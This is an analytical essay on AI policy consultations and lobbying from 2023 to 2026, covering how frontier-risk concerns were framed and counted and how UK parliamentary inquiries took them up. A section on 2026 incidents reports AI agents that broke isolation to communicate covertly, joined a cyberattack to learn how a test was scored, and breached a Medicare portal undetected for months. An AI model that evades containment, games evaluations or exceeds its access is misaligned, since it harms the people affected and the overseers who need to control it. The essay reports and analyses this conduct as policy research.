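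SB 1047 was a better test of the companies' sincerity than another consultation because it carried penalties. The Future of Life Institute's table of the companies' lobbying lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents of the bill. Anthropic also objected at first and helped to soften it, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but the companies' letters are public.

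OpenAI's response to the Action Plan request did not ask for any binding federal rules on frontier models. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 only because it preferred federal rules to state ones. It may have judged that this administration would never accept licences, and that asking for them would waste some of its 15 pages. That would explain why it dropped licences, but not why it also wanted to stop the states from acting.

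Google changed less, since it had never wanted a new agency. It still thought that existing regulators should handle particular uses of AI and that NIST should lead on standards. But it now demanded pre-emption and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers.

Microsoft endorsed a licensing agency in 2023 but had dropped that request by March 2025. Its main requests then included faster permits, support for NIST, and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Microsoft had already told NIST, in a consultation under Biden's order, that it was committed to contributing to standards for safety evaluations.

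In the 2024 consultation on open weights, Meta (2024) argued that openness leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". In 2025 it called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", and Platformer found that its submission did not contain the word "safety". Meta had already raised foreign competition in 2024, however, when it warned that restrictions would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*.

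Andreessen Horowitz's position needed little change because it had opposed restrictions all along. Of the three companies that in 2023 had wanted compulsory rules for the most capable models, only Anthropic still asked for any in its main requests, and only conditionally.

### Anthropic's case for testing

Anthropic began by saying it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It compared such systems to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It then reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The American and British AI safety institutes had taken part in the testing.

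It therefore argued that the government should first acquire the staff, secure computers and test methods needed to assess any powerful model. Companies should have to test their models only if evidence showed critical national security risks, and officials would need this capacity to gather and judge that evidence.

In 2023 Anthropic asked for compulsory registration of large training runs and compulsory outside red teaming. By 2025 it had dropped the request for registration and made the duty to test conditional on evidence. Gathering evidence first is reasonable if the main obstacle is ignorance. But nobody said how much evidence would be enough, so a government that disliked regulation could keep gathering it indefinitely.

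The vocabulary changed as well. "Safety" appears in the submission only in names, such as the AI Safety Institute, and "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" don't appear. Platformer compares Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. This fairly describes the tactics, but it suggests that the security argument was only a disguise for safety concerns. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are security problems by any definition, and Anthropic had already raised them with NTIA in 2023.

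Describing frontier risks as national security concerns obscured loss of control more than misuse. Misuse tests measure how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm, while loss-of-control tests have to measure what the model does by itself, such as evading monitoring or copying itself to another computer. In 2023 Anthropic had described its work on self-copying models in some detail. Its closest reference in 2025 was a request for a study on controlling and securing highly agentic models, in a list that otherwise dealt mostly with espionage and theft.

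The security framing can also lead to remedies that someone afraid of losing control of AI might not want. If the danger is that China gets powerful AI first, the natural response is to build faster, and Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. But building faster leaves less time to make the technology safe. People who hold both worries can reconcile them by arguing that a large lead would let American developers slow down at a critical moment. Anthropic called for a "durable lead" but did not make that argument.

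Several research groups wrote in similar terms. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, asked for a "national security-focused model evaluation capacity" and support for American open-source AI (IFP 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) organised its advice around trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries. Rights advocates adapted too, with CDT (2025) presenting trust and the protection of rights as ways to achieve innovation and American leadership.

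The large developers could also leave frontier risk to their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum told the White House that the science of AI security and safety was "still nascent" and that the government should keep investing in it. As members, Meta and Amazon supported research on frontier risk through the Forum while saying much less about it in their own names.

Some AI safety campaigners avoid talk of extinction for a separate reason. They argue that it fails to mobilise people because it sounds like science fiction and gives them nothing obvious to do, while a lost job or a chatbot that harms a child is a concrete grievance. The evidence for this is limited. Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines raised concern about existential harm, but they did not measure whether anyone then wrote to a politician. The Australian workshops of 2023 suggest that practical help may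 matter more than the choice of words. National security language does little to solve the campaigners' problem, since it is aimed at officials rather than the public.

### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues made the most complete study of the consultation. They read 45 responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital organisations, six from industry associations, three from other large companies and 11 from academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort all 10,068 responses by type of respondent and assign each one up to two of six "worldviews" from an earlier paper by Carvão and others.

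| Worldview | What the model had to look for | Examples from the close reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, deregulation and competitiveness | OpenAI, Meta, True Ventures |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | IBM, Microsoft, Intel |
| Open AI Innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Safety Advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
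| Public Interest AI | Rights, consent and equity | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft |

The model discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one containing the line "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" After a few corrections by hand, 9,583 remained: 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 from civil society. The model found no valid second worldview in 463 of the civil society comments. Most of these opposed the direction of AI development outright, and many described training on creative work as theft.

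Carvão and colleagues found that industry wanted American leadership and few binding rules but disagreed about much else. Frontier laboratories and internet platforms tended to be accelerationist, while older suppliers such as IBM stressed trust. Venture capital firms wanted the least regulation. Industry respondents rarely mentioned discrimination, which was a central concern for groups such as the Leadership Conference. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" in industry, and Anthropic was the notable exception.

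### How far to trust the categories

The first difficulty is that Carvão and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 85% agreement between the two models on worldview labels when each model could choose two labels. If each model picked two of the six labels at random, they would share at least one label 60% of the time but choose the same pair only about 7% of the time.

| What counts as agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa if the models agreed 85% of the time |
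|---|---|---|
| At least one label in common | 60% | about 0.63 |
| Both labels the same | 7% | about 0.84 |

Some labels were more common than others, so chance agreement was probably higher than this and both kappas lower. Carvão and colleagues also say they refined the prompt after the comparison, so the 85% may not apply to the final version. They did not compare the labels with a sample coded by people, but they published the data, so another researcher could.

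The prompt creates a larger problem for anyone interested in frontier risk. It instructed the model to choose National Security Hawk for any comment that stressed American leadership in the context of international competition. Many institutions opened with that theme because officials had asked how to sustain American dominance. One of a submission's two labels would then go to security, leaving one for everything else. If the rest of the submission covered both energy permits and dangerous AI systems, the model might choose Accelerationist as the second label, and the data would not record the warning about AI.

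The word "containment" is an example of the overlap because it is a marker for both Safety Advocates and National Security Hawks. Safety researchers use it to mean keeping an AI system from escaping, while security officials use it to mean limiting a rival state. Carvão and colleagues use it in the second sense when they describe Anthropic's export proposals as "diplomatic technical containment". They do not report how often the model distinguished the two senses.

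Intel's place among the Safety Advocates is hard to defend. The company recommended hardware that protects data while a computer is processing it, and ways to train models without moving private data off its owner's machines. These are sound security measures, but they have little to do with the "long-term and catastrophic risks" in the study's definition of that group. Intel also appears among the Responsible AI Advocates and the Open AI Innovators. Without Intel, Anthropic would be the only company in the safety group, which would strengthen the study's main finding.

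Carvão and colleagues also draw the line between Big Tech and Small Tech inconsistently. Their definition of Big Tech includes Apple and Nvidia, but the list of 16 that they gave the model leaves out both. Under the prompt's rules, a submission from Nvidia would count as Small Tech.

In the totals for all 9,318 comments, civil society included private individuals, universities, governments, every trade association, and large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase. The close reading kept these groups apart. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan wanted the federal government to pre-empt state AI laws, a position that Carvão and colleagues treat as a dividing line between industry and civil society. Separate studies of individuals' comments are a better guide than the totals to what the public wrote.

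Carvão and colleagues also quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime". In the version it published, Anthropic wrote that the theft could "significantly harm" the regime, so the quotation makes Anthropic sound slightly more alarmed than it was.

These problems do not overturn the finding that few companies made safety a priority, because that finding rests mainly on the close reading of 45 responses. They do matter if a reader takes "largely absent" to mean that companies had stopped mentioning mass harm. OpenAI asked for standards to protect frontier models from national security risks and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the dangers. Google wanted the government to keep the ability to evaluate models for the same dangers. The Frontier Model Forum was not one of the six industry associations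 in the close reading. All three still used frontier-risk language, now framed as a security concern, but support for binding rules had almost disappeared.

### What the July plan kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews describes it as a 28-page plan mostly aimed at removing barriers, including through another attempt to discourage state regulation.

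Officials nevertheless kept a section on frontier models in the plan's part on international diplomacy and security, under a heading about putting the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". A section on biosecurity follows it. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the officials' view that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", with cyberattacks among the examples.

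Even an administration that mocked worry about AI safety acknowledged that new dangers might come soon. These dangers involved weapons and adversaries, so officials could acknowledge them without accepting any claims about misaligned AI.

The plan did not adopt Anthropic's proposal to require tests if the evidence became strong enough. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA policy database, notes that the plan applies mainly to government rather than to private companies. It also lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the research priorities. Researchers who worry about loss of control want this work because it might reveal a model's hidden aims. Military buyers want it because they need to know when a system will fail.

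In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic had asked the administration to preserve the institute, and OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" it.

Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, and it called for stricter export controls and transparency standards. The overlap is real but is weak evidence of influence, because Google, the Institute for Progress and the Frontier Model Forum had also asked for government testing.

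Fairness concerns did much worse than frontier-risk concerns. Officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Frontier-risk advocates had found a security argument that the administration would accept. Rights groups had also tried to adapt, by arguing that adoption depended on trust, but the administration regarded much of their agenda as the bias it wanted to remove.

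The next request, published in September by the White House science office (OSTP), went further in the same direction. *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked respondents to identify existing federal laws and rules that hold AI back, so people who wanted new safeguards had to argue against the premise of the question.

Some of the companies later returned to the idea of special treatment for frontier models. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google suggested a frontier AI regulatory organisation similar to existing self-governing bodies. According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, Andreessen Horowitz proposed a federal office to study AI's security capabilities and wanted states to keep enforcing their own laws against harmful uses.

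*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes Google for treating national security dangers as exceptional and deserving of a new institution while leaving most other harms to existing law. Google argues that chatbots and similar products raise consumer problems that regulators already know how to handle. That is true of some harms, such as fraud, but less convincing for discrimination, where rights groups had told NTIA in 2023 that existing checks were too weak.

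## 2025 and 2026: studies of whose comments governments used

The White House received more than 10,000 responses to its Action Plan request, and the plan had a section on frontier models but little of what rights groups wanted. Several researchers have since studied whose comments the plan reflects, and others have studied how governments used comments in Canada, Australia and Colombia. The findings depend heavily on whose comments a researcher counts and how, because individuals and organisations wrote about very different things.

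### What individuals wrote about

Individuals who responded to the Action Plan request wrote overwhelmingly about copyright. The clearest count is in IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). The think tank, which had made its own submission, used AI to extract recommendations from every response and put them in a searchable database. It attributed 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions (93%) to individuals. About 95% of these related to AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. Over 90% were negative and extremely short, and about 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

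IFP gives no figure for individuals who feared a catastrophe. If its 95% figure is right, about 470 individuals wrote about something other than copyright, so at most about 5% could have written about catastrophe alone. More could have mentioned it alongside copyright.

Imbue's *The need for trust* gives a more direct measure for NTIA's 2023 consultation on AI accountability. Imbue, an AI company, took the comments it had counted earlier and examined only those from individuals. It removed 64 that were duplicates, very short, very long or otherwise unsuitable, which left 1,198. It then had GPT-4 answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether the commenter feared that AI systems would "behave out of control".

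Worries about job loss and copyright were much more common than worries about uncontrollable systems or discrimination. Three-quarters of the individuals called for regulation. Among the commenters, 21% described themselves as artists, while artists make up 1.6% of the American workforce.

Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* explains how the company checked the model's answers. Its staff coded 18 comments by hand, and 406 people recruited online coded 929 comments, with three people reading each. Both the model and the recruits were more likely to report a concern that was absent than to miss one that was present. The recruits were least consistent on the questions about AI lacking human values and AI behaving out of control.

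False positives matter most when a concern is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 1,198 commenters really feared uncontrollable AI, and that the model wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. That would add 57 people, so about half of the flagged comments would be mistakes. But false positives inflate the count, so they don't weaken Imbue's finding that the fear was relatively uncommon.

### Canada's summary and a newsroom's count

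Canada's industry department (ISED) consulted on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. About 83% of participants said they were responding as individuals.

ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes, and staff reviewed the results. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists concerns including bias, privacy breaches, job losses, the environmental footprint of data centres and the unauthorised use of creative works. Its account of the public's answers does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. The closest items are misuse of AI in sensitive sectors, weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and calls to keep a human involved in decisions.

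Some participants may still have raised the subject. ISED gave no figures for its themes, so readers cannot tell how common a concern had to be to appear. If 3% of participants, about 340 people, had written about losing control of AI, an accurate summary of the main themes could still have left their concern out.

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, is an attempt to supply the missing figures. BetaKit's journalists built keyword lists for four themes and used a short program to search the submissions for those words.

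| Theme | Share of entries containing a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

The journalists also report 35.6% for economic benefits and 34.6% for AI harms. If the second figure combines ethical and environmental harms, about nine in ten of the entries on the environment also contained an ethics keyword, so the table's rows for those two harms mostly count the same entries.

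BetaKit does not explain whether an "entry" is a person's whole submission or a single answer. It found more than 89,000 growth keywords, or about 22 per matching entry if entries are whole submissions and four if they are single answers. In the second case, someone who answered 20 questions counts 20 times. The keywords are also an imprecise measure of opinion. "Ethical" was on the list for ethical harms, so a company that promised ethical AI would count as mentioning a harm.

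The bigger limitation for frontier-risk language is that BetaKit took its four themes from the government's summary, so its check also missed anything the department's models had overlooked. "Risk" was the fifth most common word family in the submissions, but it could refer to anything from a bad investment to human extinction.

Of the three counts, only Imbue's used the data to address a question about control. The Canadian figures include the 17% of participants who responded for organisations.

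| Analysis | Loss of control or catastrophe | Copyright | Jobs | Privacy | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue, US individuals, 2023 | Much less common than jobs or copyright | One of the two main concerns | One of the two main concerns | Less common | Not asked |
| IFP, US individuals, 2025 | No figure | About 95% | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| BetaKit, Canada, 2025 | Not a theme | Not a theme | Not a theme | Part of ethical harms (32%) | 27% |

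### How a summary loses disagreement

Canada also appointed an expert task force, whose members produced 32 reports. The government published these in full, so readers can compare them with the official summary. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, found that the government had understated the experts' disagreements, especially on trust and safety. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The official summary presented trust as an agreed objective and largely left out the dispute about how to regulate.

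Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports, so the comparison is partly between two sets of machine summaries. The task force reports are public, however, so anyone can check them. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, a critique of the method, points out that the department also copied or paraphrased some of its models' output in the final text.

This kind of smoothing is a particular danger for frontier-risk language, because a model that looks for common themes tends to leave out claims that few people make, even serious ones. Imbue had noticed the problem when it asked language models to summarise its own comments. The summaries often hid important content, so it switched to yes-or-no questions.

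The timetable may have affected who took part in Canada's consultation. The public had a month to respond, and Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the deadline was not extended, although the task force's reports did not appear until February. Human rights groups objected to the short deadline and to what they saw as an industry slant, and their open letter led to a rival public consultation.

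### What organisations wrote, and how much

IFP identified 721 organisations' submissions on the Action Plan and extracted 4,784 recommendations. It sorted these into 20 topics, and a recommendation could belong to more than one.

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
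| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

"Evidence of risks" is the closest topic to frontier-risk language. It includes compulsory testing by frontier model developers, incident reporting, and money for the AI Safety Institute, but also general research on explaining AI decisions, which many people want for fairness. Some frontier-risk proposals, such as mandatory red-teaming of advanced systems, went under security instead. The 605 recommendations therefore can't be used to count the organisations that feared a catastrophe.

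Compared with other organisations, frontier developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, and concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation. Several of them also asked for government testing, which is compatible with this pattern. A company that wrote two pages on testing and ten on power lines and state laws would appear, in a count of recommendations, to be concerned mostly with infrastructure and deregulation.

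Length gives organisations another advantage. *Listening at Scale* (Meyers, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, used OpenAI models to analyse all the comments and classified 86% as negative. The negative comments averaged 227 words and made up about 2 million of the collection's roughly 4.5 million words. The other 14% contained about 2.5 million, or roughly 1,800 words each. This smaller group therefore gets more than half the weight in an analysis that counts words, but a seventh in one that counts submissions.

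Institutions generally wrote longer responses than individuals and scored higher on structure and evidence. Many individual comments scored so low for argument and accuracy that Meyers added a score for passion to avoid accidentally screening them out. An official with little time might well begin with the best-argued documents, and so read mostly responses from institutions. Meyers chose the models by having another OpenAI model grade their work on about 500 comments, so the scores are only a rough guide.

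### Which comments the Action Plan resembles

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the Action Plan directly with the letters different groups had sent in for it. They cleaned the text of the letters, grouped them by type of author, such as academia, individuals and the private sector, and used topic modelling and word frequencies to find the main subjects.

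A typical topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. It might put "grid", "permit" and "transmission" in one group and "artist", "stolen" and "consent" in another. Researchers interpret each group as a topic, then compare how prominent it is in different sets of documents. They don't have to choose the topics in advance, which is an advantage over keyword lists like BetaKit's.

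Karakanta and colleagues found that individuals were strongly concerned about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with how AI develops. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and represented individuals' concerns less well.

The method is poorly suited to finding frontier-risk language. A claim that appears in 1% of documents rarely has enough distinctive vocabulary to form its own topic, and a theme as broad as the impact of AI on life could include lost commissions, higher electricity bills and extinction. "Security" is similarly broad, and Anthropic and others had put frontier risks under that heading, so a match between companies and the plan on security may include some frontier-risk language.

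Some of the resemblance could also come from a shared professional vocabulary, because the plan is a policy document and companies employ people to write those. A four-sentence complaint about stolen drawings would not look like a government plan even if officials agreed with all of it.

The privacy professionals' association IAPP made a different comparison, reading 755 submissions from organisations against the final plan. Subtracting the Institute for Progress's 9,313 individuals from 10,068 also leaves 755, so the two analyses are close on who counts as an organisation. The institute's lower figure of 721 comes from its narrower search for submissions likely to contain substantive ideas.

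IAPP found that the plan included popular requests for AI education and retraining, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It omitted equally popular requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses. The plan also gave top priority to removing "woke AI" from government, which only a few organisations had emphasised.

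Organisations thus lost several arguments too, and the proposals that succeeded mostly suited aims the administration had announced in January. IAPP does not report how many organisations made each request or raised catastrophic risk, so its judgement about what counts as a trend is hard to check. It saw slight concessions to supporters of guardrails, including research into how AI systems work so that people could control them better.

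### Why resemblance does not prove influence

Officials had set out much of the Action Plan's agenda before anyone commented, and companies then wrote about the topics officials had listed. Their comments would therefore have closely matched the plan even if nobody in the White House had read them.

Copyright is more informative because nearly all the individuals raised it and the plan did not mention it. When President Trump announced the plan, he said copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. The omission and his remark are good evidence that the individuals did not influence the policy. They do not prove that companies did, since OpenAI had wanted the plan to protect its training on copyrighted work and did not get that either.

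If 2,000 people send the same campaign letter, researchers will count one opinion if they delete duplicates and 2,000 if they keep them. Neither figure is the number of people who reached the view independently. A search for exact copies also misses letters in which each sender has changed a sentence. Grouping near-identical letters and reporting both the number of groups and the number of letters would help.

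Imbue is unusually frank that respondents choose whether to take part. It thinks such data can show what share of respondents hold a view, or that at least some people hold it, but not how the general public feels. BetaKit was less careful. It wrote that Canadians were as concerned about harms as they were excited about economic benefits, but its figures describe people who filled in a government form in October.

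### Judging governments by their replies

Aaronson and Moreno studied influence by looking at what governments told people after three consultations: NTIA's on open-weight models, Colombia's on a draft AI roadmap in early 2024, and Australia's on its 2023 discussion paper. They asked how officials publicised each consultation, what background information they provided, who responded, and whether there was evidence that officials used the responses.

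They then placed each government on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body. The scale has five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Between "consult" and "involve", they added "acknowledge" and "responsive". All three governments reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive".

Colombia is the clearest case. Its science ministry released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, closed the consultation on 6 February and published the final version on 12 February. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not indicate any changes.

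In the United States, the head of NTIA said the agency had "listened to concerns" but gave no details, and Aaronson and Moreno criticise its report for not showing how comments had shaped it. Individuals made up about three-quarters of commenters, most comments seem to have favoured open models, and NTIA decided against restricting them. Individuals therefore sometimes get the outcome they want, although NTIA may have had other reasons for its decision.

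Australia's low rating is harder to defend. About 550 people attended its town hall and roundtables. Officials took up suggestions from an anonymous individual and the Insurance Council of Australia, and explained how the feedback had influenced the creation of their temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno describe all this but conclude that no government really changed its policy in response to comments. Yet Australia's interim response adopted the category of frontier models, as some submissions had requested. The rating makes sense only if a change of policy means new legal duties, because Australia created none for frontier models.

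Aaronson and Moreno's scale measures how well a government documents its response, which may not match how much the comments influenced its decisions. Officials can adopt an idea without crediting anyone, or thank the public for a decision they had already made. Aaronson and Moreno also did not count the subjects people raised, so their ratings cannot show whether governments treated warnings about catastrophe differently from worries about jobs or privacy.

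Comparing drafts with final versions would be a stronger test, because a researcher could list the changes and look for submissions that had asked for them. This is possible for Colombia's roadmap and Australia's two papers, but not for the Action Plan, which had no public draft. Even a change that matches a submission can have another cause. For example, the Bletchley summit may have led to Australia's new category of frontier models.

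## 2026: AI incidents and the return of loss of control to parliamentary inquiries

Until 2026, people who warned governments about loss of control were mostly describing something that had not happened outside a test. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of November two British committees had called for new legislation, American consumer groups had written to the Senate about existential risk, and Australia had a proposal for duties on frontier developers.

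### What the agents did

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The Medicare breach was smaller. Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor but said the incident itself was "completely unacceptable". According to the magazine Information Age, the government did not hear of the breach until September, about three months after it happened.

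In both incidents AI systems clearly acted outside human direction, which is half of what loss of control means. It is harder to judge whether people could readily have stopped them, but Australian officials could not have done so during the three months when they were unaware.

In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The House of Lords Library added that nobody knew whether AI systems would use them. In July 2026 the agents did use the capabilities they had, though only to find out about a test. That removes one reason for doubt, but it is only weak evidence about extinction, because the damage from a loss of control depends on what the system can reach and what it is trying to do.

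### What Parliament had heard before June

Loss of control had already come up at Westminster on 8 January, when Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. He cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax could quote an intelligence chief, whereas Huw Price and CSER had needed to defend their own forecasts when they wrote to Parliament in 2016 and 2017.

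Ministers gave loss of control less emphasis. On 25 February Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He had just returned from an AI summit in India that, he said, drew 250,000 people. He praised British leadership at Bletchley but called the conversation there "very insular, elite", with about 250 people discussing "super long-term risk". He welcomed the shift towards harms people were already suffering, including harms to children and to women and girls. Eight days later, in a written parliamentary answer, he said that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously and that the AI Security Institute was studying it. The two statements are compatible, since a minister can fund research on a danger he thinks is remote.

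On 14 April, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the computer scientist Wendy Hall told MPs that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". Anthropic had just declared its Mythos model too dangerous to release, and Hall recalled OpenAI doing much the same with a GPT model in February 2019. She accepted that the companies were partly being careful, but thought much of it was marketing. She also thought there was still time to develop ways of measuring the risks, because progress was slower than Silicon Valley claimed.

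Hall was open to safety rules. She compared releasing untested products to an experiment "that we cannot undo", and wanted Britain to build an industry that tests AI systems before release.

### A human rights inquiry and a ban on uncontrollable AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected people's rights against AI. It received over 70 submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses. The committee lists Ravi Naik and David Leslie, a critic of the talk of historic turning points around frontier AI, as the first witnesses it questioned. It later heard from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Responsible AI UK, a barrister, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Law Society. Google, Microsoft, Meta, regulators and Narayan also gave evidence.

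The Joint Committee on Human Rights published the resulting report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It had heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It objected that developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks.

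So far this is the fairness framing, but on 17 December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also questioned two American academics about superintelligence, in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Lord Alton of Liverpool, in the chair, opened by quoting Stephen Hawking's warning about machines that redesign themselves and supersede people. The Commons committee of 2016 had also quoted Hawking but left the warning out of its conclusions.

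Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the members that no company had published a serious account of how it would control a superintelligent system. Based on prediction markets, he expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and he put the chance at about 90%. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, was more sceptical about superintelligence and preferred to talk about jobs, schools and mental health. But he reminded the members how badly forecasters had done. In 2022 the best of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems won gold in 2025.

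Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had been sent a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence. He asked the witnesses how worried they were, on a scale of one to ten, about the most basic human right, the right to life. Yampolskiy answered eleven. Mollick said four or five, then five, but told the members, "do not let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s".

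Swayne had raised extinction as a human rights matter, and the committee largely took up his concern. It recommended a ban on certain uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions. The ban would also cover the development and provision of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that risk very serious harm, including "the capacity to evade effective human control" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A public consultation would settle the exact list.

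The members noted that they had stopped taking evidence before the incidents. They agreed the final text only on 9 September, so the summer's news may have led them to strengthen it, but the warnings they had on record were from the previous winter.

A reader could easily miss this recommendation. The report contains 59 findings, including 20 recommendations, and its summary mentions only a ban on "the most dangerous uses". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as its examples of possible bans. Anyone who classified the inquiry from its summary or press notice alone would put it under fairness and find no frontier-risk language.

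The ban has two weaknesses. First, someone would have to decide whether a system could evade control before it was built, and the members set no threshold for that decision. Second, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and a British law could stop them from offering a system in Britain but not from making it. Yampolskiy wanted national bans but thought they would at best delay the problem.

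### The business committee changes course

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which was the Business and Trade Committee when Hall spoke to it in April, invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of deception, unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing". This time the MPs raised loss of control themselves,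 whereas in 2017 CSER had to fit its warning to the Lords under a question about ethics.

Eleven witnesses appeared on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel consisted of four researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. Representatives of the four companies came next, followed by the director of the AI Security Institute with two senior civil servants. No rights group, trade union or consumer body took part in the session.

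The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee formally launched its inquiry the next day. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it explained that it would issue narrow calls for written evidence on particular strands rather than begin with a single open call. The MPs finished their first report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. An open call would have taken longer, as the human rights inquiry shows. But open calls also bring in evidence from people no committee would think to invite, and most warnings about catastrophic risk reached Parliament that way before 2023.

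The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November. The MPs wrote that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks" and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

- no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
- no statutory power to get access to models
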